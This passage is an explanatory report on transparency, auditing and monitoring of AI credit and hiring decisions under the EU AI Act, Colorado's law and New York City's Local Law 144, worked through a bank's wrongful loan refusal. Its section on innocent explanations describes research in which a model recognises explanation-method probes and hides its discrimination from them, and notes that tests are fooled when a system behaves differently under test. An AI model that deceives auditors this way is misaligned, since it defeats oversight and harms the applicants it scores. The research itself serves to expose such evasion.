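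The instructions must state the system's expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Good instructions might state that about 20 in every 10,000 files contain somebody else's debts, mostly the files of people with common names. The bank's officers would then know to compare dates of birth before refusing an applicant with a name like Smith.

The agency might argue that the software that matches records to people isn't part of the AI system, so the instructions needn't cover it. The bank is poorly placed to fill that gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and representative only to the extent that it controls them, and the bank controls the application form but not the payment records. (The agency still has to keep its data accurate under the GDPR.)

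The instructions also describe the system in general, whereas the applicant wants to know about her own case. Article 13 doesn't explicitly require the agency to send the reasons with each score, but it does require the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output. The bank could argue that nobody can interpret a score of 0.76 on its own, and the agency could reply that it means a 76% chance of repayment.

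The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) links what the bank receives more directly to what it must tell the applicant. It requires a developer to give deployers, such as the bank, the information they reasonably need for their notices to consumers.

| What the bank would receive | EU AI Act, Article 13 | Colorado's act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose | Intended uses and known harmful uses |
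| Accuracy | Expected level and what may affect it | Known limitations, but no figure |
| Results for particular groups | When appropriate | Not listed |
| Training data | When appropriate | Categories, as far as the developer knows them |
| Help with explanations | The system's own means of explaining its output, where it has any | What the bank reasonably needs for its notices |
| Changes | Those the provider planned in advance | Notice of any material update |
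| Gaps | No duty to point them out | The developer must say if it has withheld information it owes for those notices |

The EU list is better for judging whether to buy a system, and Colorado's is better for answering a customer. But under Colorado's rules, if the developer leaves information out, the customer may not get it either. An applicant can ask the bank where its data about her came from, and the bank has to answer only to the extent that the developer gave it the necessary information.

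Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers to report known risks of discrimination to deployers and the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering them, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Under the new act, an agency that found its model underrated women would probably have to tell the bank, since it must disclose known risks, but it wouldn't have to tell the attorney general.

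### When the bank becomes the provider

A bank can also take over the provider's duties, sometimes without meaning to. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when a company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training chapter from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, gives the example of a bank that uses a fraud-detection system to assess credit risk. The bank must then produce technical documentation for a model it didn't build.

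The original developer must help the new provider. This July's amendment specifies that, where relevant, this means handing over sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the developer owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor of fraud software can therefore protect itself with a sentence in its contract, and a bank that turns the software into a high-risk system anyway takes on all of a provider's duties without any right to the documents.

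That seems fair to the vendor, which never offered to score borrowers. It also has the odd result that a bank that put its own name on the agency's scoring system would be entitled to documents that an ordinary customer can't demand. Few banks, though, would take on a provider's duties just to get them.

### The bank's own assessment

Before first using a high-risk credit-scoring system, the bank will have to assess how that use could affect people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* imposes the same duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and insurers that use AI to price life and health cover. A private employer using a recruitment tool is generally exempt.

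The bank must describe how it will use the system and how often, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe its human oversight and say what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

This would at least make the managers think about wrong refusals before choosing a threshold. But the bank uses the agency's instructions to help identify the risks, and it may reuse an assessment the agency has made. If the instructions mention people with short credit histories but leave out people with common names, the bank's assessment will probably leave them out too.

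National governments may be able to require more of public bodies than the AI Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum that member states can exceed, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. On that reading, a country could make its benefits agency ask harder questions, but it couldn't add to what the Act requires providers to answer.

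### Suppliers the bank has never heard of

The agency may know little about parts of its own system. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that several companies linked by flows of data often produce an outcome together, and that each can see only a short way along the chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers but may not know who supplies its suppliers. In that case, no single company can give a full account, even if it is willing to.

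Suppose the agency starts counting gambling against applicants and buys a tool that reads their bank statements. A software firm built the tool on a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which the firm rents through a cloud company. A tenant pays her rent to Lucky Star Properties, and the model mislabels the payments as gambling. The bank sees a lower score, and the agency sees a monthly total for gambling. The software firm can find the label but can't tell why the model produced it. The model's maker doesn't know that anyone is using it to assess borrowers.

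The AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. The list in *Transparency towards Stakeholders* includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and size, and the type and origin of its training data. The software firm could not learn from these items how often the model misreads a landlord's name.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, covering the information and technical access it needs. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains why this could be hard to apply. A company that rents a model through a cloud service may have no contract with the model's maker. AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, can use a search engine or another web service. The service's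 operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether the duty covers the operator.

Testing can make up for some of what the agency can't see. Its staff could label 1,000 payments by hand and compare their labels with the tool's. If 20 of the payments are for gambling, and the tool flags all of them along with 1% of the other 980, about 10 of the 30 payments it flags will be wrong. The agency can discover this without knowing anything about the model's architecture. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, so the most useful promise its suppliers could make may be to tell it about changes.

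### The suppliers' case for limits

Suppliers worry that demands for information will spread to everyone who sells a component. Schnurr warns that if these duties are uncertain or excessive, suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses, including medical ones where AI could do a lot of good. Strict rules for a few uses could also become general requirements for products that are mostly used for something else. Suppliers have trade secrets to protect as well. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes Schnurr's paper, though the views are his own.)

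This argument is a good one in the case of a search engine, whose provider can't be expected to document it for every bank whose software might consult it. It is much weaker for an agency that sells scores to lenders, because the agency chose that market. Colorado limits a developer's duties to systems it marketed, configured or sold to influence decisions of this kind, which is roughly the right limit. Trade secrets are also less of an obstacle than they seem, since the bank mostly needs results, such as a table of error rates for different groups of borrowers, from which a competitor could learn little about the model's weights.

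### The person across the desk

Whatever the bank receives still has to reach its staff. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who regularly dealt with AI systems: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose work a system scheduled or otherwise directed. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes, took place at the participant's workplace, and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers sorted the answers into 102 categories. A second person independently coded part of the material and largely agreed with the first coder.

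The doctors could overrule their systems as part of normal practice. The workers in the third group could often depart from the system's output too, but they had to justify doing so, whereas following it needed no justification. At the banks, the system approved or refused the loan and the employee told the customer. One banker said of her customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me."

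A loan officer described a system that returned only "no" or "refer with caution". When two friends in very similar situations got opposite answers, he could do little more than apologise to the one it rejected. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt after a medical problem or a natural disaster. From experience, the managers thought these customers deserved a second look, but the system gave them few ways to record the circumstances or change the result.

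Lee and colleagues call such an employee the "explainer-of-record" and describe the problem as an asymmetry in which the worker still answers for the decision after the authority to make it has moved to the system. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a similar idea, but it concerns people who are blamed after an accident, while these employees face complaints every week.

Five bank employees are too few to show how common this is. The participants in each kind of role came mainly from one industry, so the study can't separate the effect of the role from that of banking. It also included no customers. Still, the accounts are striking because US lenders have long had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The reasons may go into the customer's letter without reaching the staff, or they may be too brief to help.

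The bankers mostly wanted to tell customers what to do next. "Which levers do I need to pull?" one asked. That is a request for recourse, and answering it wouldn't lead anyone to the stranger's missed payments. Letting branch managers add missing facts, as they wanted to, would help her more. Lee and colleagues recommend giving employees explanations they can pass on and a way to repair a case when they have information the system lacks.

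The AI Act may not give loan officers much of this. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but the duty covers only workers who will be "subject to" the system, and a credit model scores applicants rather than loan officers. Loan officers have a better claim under the duty to give human overseers the necessary training, authority and support, if "support" includes the reasons for a score.

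### Sharing responsibility in a hospital

Bagave and colleagues think doctors shouldn't have to answer alone for decisions that other organisations helped shape. A doctor who relies on an opaque model may control the decision without understanding it well enough to foresee its consequences.

A framework published in September 2025 divides accountability into three levels. At the product level, the suppliers of the data, the developers of the model and the doctors who plan the treatment each answer for the quality of what they produce. At the process level, each keeps records of how they did that work, which auditors can check. At the third level, the medical staff and the AI developers share responsibility for the final decision about the patient. Explanations help them work together, although the framework doesn't treat explanations as a complete solution.

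A radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study wanted his software to warn him when the quality of a scan might limit its performance, or when the patient's data didn't match its training data. Producing that warning would require both the developer's knowledge of the training data and the radiologist's knowledge of the scan.

Nobody has tested the framework in a hospital, and Bagave and colleagues leave open how much responsibility each side should bear. How responsibility is divided matters a great deal to the person harmed. Suppose a court awards a Colorado borrower $10,000 for discrimination and finds the agency 70% at fault and the bank 30%. Colorado's act divides fault this way and doesn't itself make either company liable for the whole amount. If the agency had gone bankrupt, she might get only $3,000. If each company were liable for the whole amount, she could collect all of it from the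 bank, which would then have to pursue the agency for its share.

The act does stop companies from using contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination. A clause that makes the bank cover the cost of the agency's discrimination, for example, is generally void. Without that rule, a large supplier could sell a biased model to small lenders and make them cover its liability.

### What buyers, workers and auditors can add

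A bank can use its contract to ask for more than the law requires. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) suggests asking which logs the buyer will get, whether it can reconstruct a decision, and what happens when the provider updates the model. For the loan, the most useful clause would require the agency to send the main reasons with every score, along with the origin of each record behind those reasons. Without such terms, a buyer can end up like the Houston school district, which couldn't recalculate its teachers' scores.

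A contract with a provider can't settle everything because, as DLA Piper points out, the deployer decides how long its reviewers have for each case and how to measure their productivity. An officer who has three minutes per file won't read the system's reasons, even if they are good.

Public bodies can set such terms for a whole market. Amsterdam drew up standard terms for buying algorithmic systems that separate the information a city needs from the information suppliers most want to protect. The supplier must say how it developed the system and with what data, and help the city explain individual decisions to residents. The city generally doesn't ask for the inner workings, such as the source code, at the outset. This is a sensible compromise, provided the city can still access the code when something goes wrong.

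Works councils, which represent employees within a company, can obtain information that the AI Act doesn't guarantee. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 92* shows that the Act preserves existing duties to consult workers. The Act also lets member states and collective agreements give workers stronger protection. In Germany, a works council that has to assess an AI system can call in an expert without first proving that it needs one. It also has a say over technology that can monitor employees.

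That power has limits. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, partly because the company couldn't see what they did there. But if a bank logged how often each officer overruled the score, its works council could bargain over those logs and insist that approving a loan at 0.76 not count against an officer. Applicants would also benefit, although the council would be acting for the officers.

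Internal checks work best when the organisation built the system itself. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's own specialists had found that an experimental recruitment tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They changed the program, but Amazon couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways and eventually abandoned it. Amazon's specialists could examine both the model and the CVs it had learned from, which the bank's auditors can't do with a score they buy.

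The auditors could still look for mixed-up files. A random sample would find very few, but if 16 of the agency's 20 mixed-up files belong to the 400 people with the most common names, a sample of 100 from that group would contain about four. The auditors would have to compare the applicants' dates of birth with those on the original accounts to recognise these files, so the bank's contract would need to give them access to the agency's records as well as the bank's.

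## What can supervisory authorities and auditors inspect?

The bank's auditors can compare dates of birth only if the credit agency agrees to show them its records, but a supervisory authority doesn't need the agency's agreement. EU data protection authorities have had strong powers of inspection since 2018. The AI Act adds powers to examine the model more deeply, but these may not cover most existing systems for years.

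### From documents to source code

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks. It can audit the company, see all the personal data involved and, following national procedure, enter the premises and examine the equipment. These powers apply whether or not a human made the decision, so the bank couldn't avoid an inspection by saying that its loan officer made it. The Dutch authority had the same powers when it investigated Uber.

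The GDPR requires accurate data, so in the loan applicant's case an inspector could ask how the agency matches missed payments to files and how often it picks the wrong person. Data protection law only indirectly addresses whether a model predicts well enough to be worth using.

The AI Act lets market surveillance authorities see more, with stricter conditions for more sensitive material. The table combines the European Commission's *Article 74*, which has the current text, with Articles 21 and 77.

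| What the authority wants | When it can have it |
|---|---|
| Documents showing that the system complies | It gives the provider its reasons (Article 21) |
| Logs that the system records automatically | It gives its reasons, and the provider controls the logs (Article 21) |
| Tests of the system | Among other cases, when an equality or other rights body asks because the documents don't settle whether someone broke the law (Article 77) |
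| Data used to train and test the model | Access is relevant and necessary for its tasks (Article 74) |
| Source code | It gives its reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has found that tests and checks of the provider's data and documents aren't enough (Article 74) |

General EU law on product safety also lets these authorities inspect premises unannounced, obtain a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. For example, an inspector could pose as a small lender and buy scores from the agency.

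Source code comes last because companies guard it most closely, but an inspector may have more need of the model's weights. They contain what the model has learned, while the code that trains it can be ordinary. Article 74 doesn't mention weights. Annex VII of the Act, on checks by outside certification bodies, refers separately to "trained models" and their parameters, so a provider could argue that a right to the source code doesn't include the weights. The authority could answer that it can't assess the system without them. For a model as simple as the agency's, the weights are probably in the documentation anyway.

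Article 78 allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data, and requires them to protect trade secrets and source code and to delete the data once they no longer need it. The applicant may therefore learn what an inspector concluded without seeing the evidence.

July's amendment did not change the wording of Articles 74 and 78, but it affects when authorities can use them. Article 21 is in the part of the Act that now starts in December 2027. Article 74 formally applies already, but its rights to data and source code cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start in December 2027. A model already in use by then stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly. For a long time, Article 58 of the GDPR may remain the main basis for inspecting the agency's present model.

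### Finding the right authority

The applicant's case could involve two market surveillance authorities. Under Article 74, the national financial supervisor generally oversees banks' AI systems. The credit agency probably isn't a regulated financial institution, so a different authority would supervise it. The financial supervisor could then examine the threshold and the officers' decisions, while the other authority examined the model. Member states must help authorities coordinate, but somebody still has to notice that both examinations concern the same case.

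An authority may also struggle to investigate a system built on another company's general-purpose model, like the one in the example of the tenant whose rent looked like gambling. The European Commission's *Article 75* lets a national authority ask the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, for information about such a model if the authority has made every appropriate effort to get it and still can't finish its investigation. The AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

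The amendment also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. An example would be a recruitment tool that OpenAI built on one of its own models. The AI Office can enter premises, seal records, question staff and order a company to explain its system. A company that refuses can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

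Member states had to name their own authorities by 2 August 2025. Enough of them were late that the amendment postponing the high-risk duties, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the delay as one reason. Staffing an authority is harder than naming one, because the work requires people who can tell whether a provider's test was any good, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

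### What equality bodies can get

Equality bodies, which help people who have suffered discrimination, and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request a company's AI Act documentation under Article 77. Under the old wording, which the European Commission's *Article 77* still shows, they could request it directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended version, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documentation from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay.

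The amendment's introductory notes describe this as a clarification, but it puts another office between the equality body and the company. The amendment also lets the equality body request information as well as documents, and the body must get it in machine-readable form. This can save statisticians from copying figures out of scanned tables. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies. Two EU directives from 2024 require countries to give equality bodies access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred.

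Article 77 covers only material that exists because of the AI Act. If an equality body suspects that the bank refuses too many women, it can get the agency's test results, but the bank may never have compiled its refusals by sex. The equality body can then ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system, with the equality body closely involved. But that test would measure only the agency's scores, and the loan officers could have widened or narrowed the gap between men and women.

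### Queries, internals and records

How much a test reveals depends on what the tester can access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more than the ability to send a system inputs and read its outputs (black-box access). They say auditors also need access to the model's internals (white-box access) and to its data, documentation and development history (outside-the-box access).

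Suppose an inspector can only send queries to a lending model. She invents 1,000 applicants and submits each one twice, as a man and as a woman. If 60 of them pass as men and fail as women, the model uses sex. If no result changes, the model may still disadvantage women through another feature. For example, it may give lower scores to people who have spent less time in their current job, in a country where women change jobs more often after having children. She can detect the lower scores by varying time in the job in her queries, but she needs the records of real applicants to learn how much this disadvantages women overall.

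Access to a model's internals helps more with some models than others. The agency's model turns a weighted sum of four features into a probability, so an inspector who received exact scores could work out all four weights and the constant from five well-chosen queries. Nobody could do that with a neural network that has millions of weights. White-box access to such a network lets a program calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input, and use this to search for the cases the network handles worst instead of guessing at them. Casper and colleagues were thinking mainly of large general-purpose models, for which their argument is strongest.

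Neither kind of access would reveal that the missed payments were a stranger's. The model treats missed payments the same way whoever owed them. The mistake is in the matching software and the agency's records, so an inspector would have to compare dates of birth or read earlier complaints to find it. Development records could also show that the agency's engineers knew about the mix-ups and decided that fixing them would cost too much.

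Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Querying a system produces concrete evidence about it, whereas documents can describe a system that differs from the one in use. Queries also work on any type of model and carry less risk of exposing secrets. This argument is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum access an audit needs may not be sufficient.

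Query results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice only if it treats a test like any other case, so Cen and Alur go too far in describing them as guaranteed to be faithful. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted to installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions while the test lasted.

Companies worry that deeper access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest inspections on the company's premises, or a remote connection that lets auditors run calculations on a model's internals without copying them. Article 74 provides for something similar when authorities examine training data.

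### Innocent explanations for a biased model

A model can be built to recognise when an explanation method is testing it and to behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. LIME, described earlier, relies on invented cases, many of which look odd. For example, it might produce a 23-year-old who has spent 30 years in her current job.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this. They trained a program to tell real records from invented ones, then used it to send records that looked invented to a harmless model and the rest to a model that discriminated. On the same German credit records that Freiesleben and colleagues later used, the discriminating model decided by gender alone. LIME was mostly testing the harmless model, so it gave an innocent feature as the main reason. The deception worked less reliably against SHAP, another popular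 method.

The researchers built this to show that it was possible; they hadn't caught a lender doing it. But a company wouldn't need anything so elaborate to give a false explanation. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a discriminatory reason and blames their clothes. They prove that a person can't detect such a lie from a single explanation. Two contradictory explanations would expose it, but finding such a pair could take a very large number of queries.

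An applicant can't tell from one letter whether it explains the score accurately, however clear it is. Somebody with access to the model has to check, preferably using real files. An inspector could take 500 applications from last March's logs, run them again through the model the agency has handed over, and see whether the scores match the ones it sent to banks. Without this comparison, the agency could give her a model with fewer problems than the one it uses. If the scores match, she can change the feature that each letter gave as the reason and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies.

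### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, the threshold in US regulators' rule of thumb. The law requires ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, but not for other characteristics such as age or disability. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though a regulator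 or a rejected candidate might use the figure against the employer under another law.

For tools that give scores, the audit reports what share of each group scored above the median, but few employers interview half of all applicants. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but that the top 20 people are 16 men and 4 women. The audit reports a ratio of 1, which indicates parity. If the employer interviews only those 20, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.25.

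Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same tool and have different duties, and each judges for itself whether the rules apply. Outsiders can't tell an employer that has no duty from one that ignores its duty, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

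Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. About half (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report has many ratios. In Wright's sample of 386 ratios from 13 reports, the remaining 4% averages slightly more than one per report.

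Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n* who applied, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*). In the example with 40 of 100 women, suppose 60 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 160 and the ratio would be 0.5. If all 60 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.25.

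On this basis, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that the missing applicants all came from one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data when there isn't enough real data. At least one auditor generated the scores with a random number function, a method that will usually show no bias.

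### What the state comptroller found

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the auditors rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

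Enforcement that depends on complaints was always likely to struggle here, because a candidate who sees no notice can't know whether the employer used a tool or whether the law covered it. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Demonstrations would be a real improvement on reading what employers have posted.

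The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients in November, describes more funding, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought his approach from the Federal Trade Commission. It is unclear whether hiring tools will be among his priorities. As of 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144.

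### Who chooses the auditor?

Local Law 144 bars auditors who have a financial stake in the company or in the outcome. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again the next year. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and none of its published audits recorded a failure, including some that lacked race or sex data for most applicants. Its clients' tools may have been unusually fair, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their audits.

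An experiment on pollution audits suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects whether they report truthfully. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which had the largest effect. But a city could adopt all of them for audits of hiring tools by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

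An auditor's independence is of limited use without access to the tool being audited. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's systems or training data. Even an honest auditor may have nothing to examine except the spreadsheet the vendor sent. The law puts duties only on employers, partly because the city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere.

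Some AI companies have recently given outside evaluators much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR therefore appears to have broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. These evaluators study the risks of the companies' most advanced models, not decisions such as refused loans, and, unlike a supervisory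 authority, they have access because the companies invited them.

### Public registers

A journalist who wants to examine a government algorithm must first know it exists. Several governments now publish registers of the algorithms they use, but these registers are incomplete. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5% of them in the public register. British departments have had to publish records of their significant algorithmic tools since early 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025.

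New York City publishes a yearly list of its own algorithmic tools under a separate law. City & State (2026) reports that the March list was the longest yet, but that the state comptroller had criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report what they use. This is null compliance again, since an agency with no entry may have no tools or may not have reported them.

The EU's planned database of high-risk systems partly avoids this problem. A provider that considers its system exempt despite a listed use, such as credit scoring, must still register it and state which exemption it relies on. July's amendment removed the requirement to publish a short summary of the reasons. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a journalist will see only that the provider has exempted itself. Public bodies must also register their use of high-risk systems, but private deployers such as the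 bank do not have to.

Even a complete entry wouldn't show whether a system is biased. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, and published their findings in 2023. They could invent recipients, change one detail at a time and see how the risk score changed, as an inspector would. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised a person's score. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, and few of the people it flagged could have known they had a score.

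## What does monitoring a system in use require?

Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their analysis of Rotterdam's model two years after the city stopped using it, too late to help the people the model had flagged. An organisation that monitors its own system can find faults early enough to undo the damage. To do so, the bank would have to keep a record of each decision, measure how often its decisions are wrong, and give someone the power to stop the score being used.

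### What to record

For the woman with a stranger's missed payments, a useful record would look something like this:

| What to record | Entry for her refusal | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income, debts, years in job and two missed payments, with the source of each; payments matched by name only | Find the stranger's payments |
| Version | The model and matching software in use that day; threshold of 0.80 | Run the file again |
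| Output | 0.76 and a recommendation to refuse | Compare it with the new result |
| Human action | Officer saw the score first, didn't open the payment records, refused after two minutes | Judge whether she was meaningfully involved |
| Reason | "Score below threshold" | See that she had no reason of her own |
| Aftermath | Dispute, correction, new decision | Look for similar files |

Many organisations monitor the system but not how people use it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from the way people and systems work together, for example when nobody is sure who was supposed to check.

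The AI Act doesn't clearly fill this gap. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes of these logs as spotting risks and substantial modifications, and helping providers and deployers monitor the system. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result (*Article 12 Record Keeping*), but the Act doesn't require a credit-scoring log to identify the loan officer.

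If officers, like some of the workers Lee and colleagues interviewed, have to give reasons only when they depart from the score, following it is less work. The bank could ask them for a one-sentence reason whether they follow the score or not.

The Act's six-month minimum storage period is short for lending, since a borrower may not default until the second year. US lenders generally have to keep records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the result.

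### A month at the bank

Suppose the system recommends 3,000 rejections in a month and the officers reverse 60 of them. The override rate, the share of the system's outputs that final decision-makers change, is 2% for these recommendations. Such a low rate could mean that the system is nearly always right or that the officers aren't reading the files.

To find out, the bank draws 300 of the remaining 2,940 rejections at random and gives them to experienced reviewers who see neither the score nor the officer's decision. The reviewers find that 30 of the 300, or 10%, were wrong. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300), or 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6.6% and 13.4%.

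If 10% of the 2,940 rejections were wrong, 294 wrong rejections still stand. Even if all 60 reversals were right, the officers corrected only 17% of the system's errors, which total about 354. In another month, the system might wrongly recommend 62 rejections and the officers reverse 60 of them. The override rate would again be 2%, but the officers would have corrected 97% of the errors.

Setting a target for the override rate would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by reversing rejections at random, which would overturn far more correct rejections than wrong ones. The bank should also have reviewers check the reversals.

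Blind reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly objected to 4% of the sound rejections, about 11 of the 30 "errors" wouldn't be errors. A second reviewer could check those 30 files. But a reviewer who works from the same file as the officer will see the same missed payments, and so would count the mix-up as a correct refusal.

Even a careful reviewer can miss rare faults such as these mix-ups, because a random sample may contain none of them. Finding none in 300 cases shows only that the rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit with no errors in *n* cases is roughly 3/*n*. The bank therefore also needs targeted checks, such as a sample of people with common names.

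### Comparing groups

The bank may also want to know whether it wrongly rejects women more often than men. The number of rejections it must review in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that the bank would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To tell 8% from 12%, it needs about 880 reviews per group. At 300 reviews a month, that takes six months. To tell 9% from 11%, it needs about 3,500 per group, which takes nearly two years.

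A small bank may never have enough cases. The agency could pool reviews from all the banks that buy its scores, if those banks judged errors the same way.

The bank probably knows applicants' sex but not their ethnicity, which is sensitive data. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act this July to let deployers do so too, in exceptional cases where it is strictly necessary. A bank would still have to persuade applicants to disclose their ethnicity, and some will reasonably wonder how else it might use that information.

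### When the applicants change

A model that worked well last year can become unreliable through drift, a change in the cases it receives or in how its inputs relate to outcomes. Lenders often check for changes in the cases with the population stability index. It compares the share of applicants in each score band when the agency tested the model, *e*, with the share now, *a*:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

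| Score band | At testing | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) = 0.084 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(0.35/0.30) = 0.008 |
| Above 0.80 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.30/0.50) = 0.102 |

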